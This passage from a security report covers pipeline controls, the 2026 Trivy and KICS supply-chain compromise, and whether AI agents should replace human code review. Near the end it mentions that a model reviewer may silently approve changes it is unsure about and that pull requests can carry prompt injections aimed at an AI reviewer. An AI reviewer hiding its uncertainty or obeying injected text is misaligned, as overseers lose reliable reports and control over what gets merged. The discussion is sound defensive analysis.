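The evidence for this kind of review comes mainly from incidents. A specialist could have stopped the Nx attack. At Cline, a specialist who asked what else the agent could access might have found the shared cache, but many competent reviewers would have missed it.

### Checks at deployment and afterwards

Some rules can take effect when the change reaches production, whoever wrote or approved it. Kubernetes has such a check built in. A team switches it on with a label on the namespace, the part of the cluster where the service runs:

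```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
metadata:
  name: tool-library
  labels:
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: restricted
```

In a namespace labelled to enforce the strictest of its Pod Security Standards, Kubernetes refuses to start any pod that breaks that standard. This check would have rejected the tool library's original manifest for its privileged mode and its access to a host folder. It would probably also have rejected every working manifest that models wrote for McCune's basic request. But the standards cover only pods, so the check would have accepted the lines that granted administrator rights over the whole cluster. Someone also needs to be responsible for keeping the label in place, because none of the ten scanners in Krieger's test detected when it was missing.

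Cloud accounts can have similar limits. Amazon's account-wide block on public storage keeps a bucket private even if a template declares it public. Restricting what the deployment role may do limits the damage from an unsafe template that reviewers miss. Google advised this restriction after the Nx theft.

GitHub's own workflow limits apply to whole jobs, so every step in a job has the same token permissions. Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) examined 12,915 jobs from popular repositories and found that 46.3% gave steps more rights than they needed. Their system, Granite, keeps the real token away from the steps and checks each request to GitHub against the rights that step should have. In 42 jobs with excess rights, it removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it and added about 8% to a step's running time.

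Granite would prevent an action that shrinks images from approving pull requests, for example, but it doesn't protect other secrets in the job, such as a cloud key. It also works only on self-hosted runners, which carry the risks described earlier for public repositories. Most teams can get part of the benefit by putting an action that needs write access in its own job.

Teams also need to scan running clusters. *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Kubernetes Environments* (Trecek, 2026) is a study for the SANS Institute, a security training organization. Trecek deployed ten deliberately flawed manifests on Amazon's Kubernetes service and compared scans of the files with scans of the live cluster. The flaws followed the list of top Kubernetes risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Trecek concludes that teams need several tools and should keep checking both the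 code and the cluster.

Ten planted flaws from a well-known list can't show how much the combination would find elsewhere, but scanning both the manifests and the running cluster has a clear practical benefit. For example, a scan of the tool library's corrected manifest would find nothing wrong even while the old administrator rights were still active in the cluster.

### The compromise of Trivy and KICS

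A scanner is itself third-party software that runs in the pipeline. In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy and KICS, two of the scanners Shaw used, to steal secrets.

According to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), from Trivy's owner Aqua, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub workflows in late February and stole a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed this on March 1 and replaced its credentials but missed some, much as Cline had done a few weeks earlier. On March 19, the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also pointed 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, the action that runs Trivy in a pipeline, to malicious code.

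A pipeline that referred to one of those tags ran the new code without any change to its own files. The code collected secrets, including those in the runner's memory, before performing the real scan, so the log looked normal. The attackers had copied the author, date and message of each original commit. GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge next to the moved tags, possibly because the attackers had published immutable releases after moving them.

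The Trivy team contained the attack after about three hours, but some users could have run the malicious action until the next morning. On March 22, the attackers published two more malicious Trivy images and made internal Aqua repositories public.

According to Datadog Security Labs, the same group, known as TeamPCP, used stolen credentials to release a malicious version of Checkmarx's KICS and also moved its version tags. Aqua is a little more cautious about who was responsible, because the group's name appears in the malware itself, which could be a false lead.

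Pipelines that had pinned `trivy-action` to an earlier commit would not have followed the moved tags. Datadog found that 71% of organizations never pin any of their actions to a commit. Pinning the action only partly protects a pipeline, because the action may load another action or program that isn't pinned. In March, GitHub announced a way to lock these indirect dependencies too, which it planned to release around September.

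A team should also assume that a scanner may one day turn malicious, and give it as little as possible to steal:

```yaml
name: Scan infrastructure files
on: pull_request
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  scan:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@<commit>
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@<commit>
        with:
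          scan-type: config
          exit-code: "1"
```

This job has no secrets, and its token can only read the repository. On GitHub's own runners, a malicious scanner could copy a private project's code or falsely report that it found no problems, but it couldn't steal the registry token or the cloud credential. Those belong in the deployment job, which doesn't need a scanner.

Delaying updates also helps. Aqua adds new versions of the open-source Trivy to its commercial product only after a delay and a security review, and it reports that the malicious version never got into that product.

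### The case against human review

All these layers take time, and the specialist's time is the most expensive. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents should replace most human review. He writes that developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and that studies at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom find deep bugs. Agents can read the whole project, run the tests and propose a fix at any hour.

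Monperrus is especially critical of the common practice of requiring a person to approve code written by an agent. He argues that people can't keep up with the volume, so they approve whatever looks plausible and passes its tests, and their approval gives false assurance. He proposes that an independent agent review each change and that people step in only when the agent is uncertain or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

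The point about volume is well supported by He and colleagues' study of one company, where written comments from human reviewers became rarer as output doubled. The claim that agents already review well enough is weaker, because Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies heavily on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs and existing tests are used to check the fixes. An agent can do well on it without noticing that a role has too many permissions.

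Bin Bari's master's thesis at the University of Turku, *A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and LLM-Based IaC Security Misconfiguration Detection* (2026), provides a more direct test. Four models and three scanners looked for 86 known flaws in Terraform projects. Each model did this once without examples and once with similar, labeled examples.

| Tool | Flaws found, of 86 | Reports that were correct |
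|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with examples | 82 | 41% |
| tfsec | 79 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no examples | 78 | 39% |
| Checkov | 75 | 39% |
| GPT-5.1, with examples | 74 | 31% |
| Terrascan | 45 | 38% |
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 44 | 32% |

The best model missed only four flaws, but more than half of its reports were false alarms. It also found problems that depend on context. In one case, Claude and GPT-5.1 flagged a "test" label and a public address in what should have been a production setup, which all three scanners missed. The comparison may understate the models' ability, because Bin Bari labeled the flaws by starting with tfsec's output and then checking it by hand. Newer models may also do better.

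Firouzi and colleagues had found much lower rates with older models. In both studies, a model's results depended heavily on the prompt or the examples it received. Teams therefore need to test an AI reviewer on their own files, including some with known flaws, before relying on it.

Human experts also disagree, so they are an imperfect standard. The three specialists who rated severity for Krieger and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote, and Fares and colleagues needed a third person when two disagreed about a workflow. Shaw and Chauhan classified some of the same prompts differently. Some apparent mistakes by AI reviewers may therefore be questions on which competent people differ. This is a reason to have reviewers write down who can reach the change and what could go wrong, so others can check their reasoning.

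Monperrus acknowledges several weaknesses in his proposal. A model may silently approve a change it is unsure about, whereas an unsure human reviewer will usually say so. A model may also overlook the kinds of flaws it tends to write, so he suggests using several different models and specialized security reviewers. Finally, a pull request can contain a prompt injection, so an AI reviewer that can approve changes is an attractive target.

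He also exempts high-risk changes, including security-critical parts of regulated systems and changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. Many of the files in the tool library's pipeline are arguably high-risk, so his argument conflicts less with expert review of infrastructure than its title suggests. Deciding which changes are high-risk is difficult, and a reviewing agent left to decide can misjudge a file like the Nx title check, which looked routine. A team can instead decide in advance by listing sensitive paths, and an owner rule that names people keeps an AI reviewer's approval from being enough.

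This would let the team review most changes however it prefers, since few of the agents' pull requests that Soualhi and Suleiman studied touched infrastructure files.
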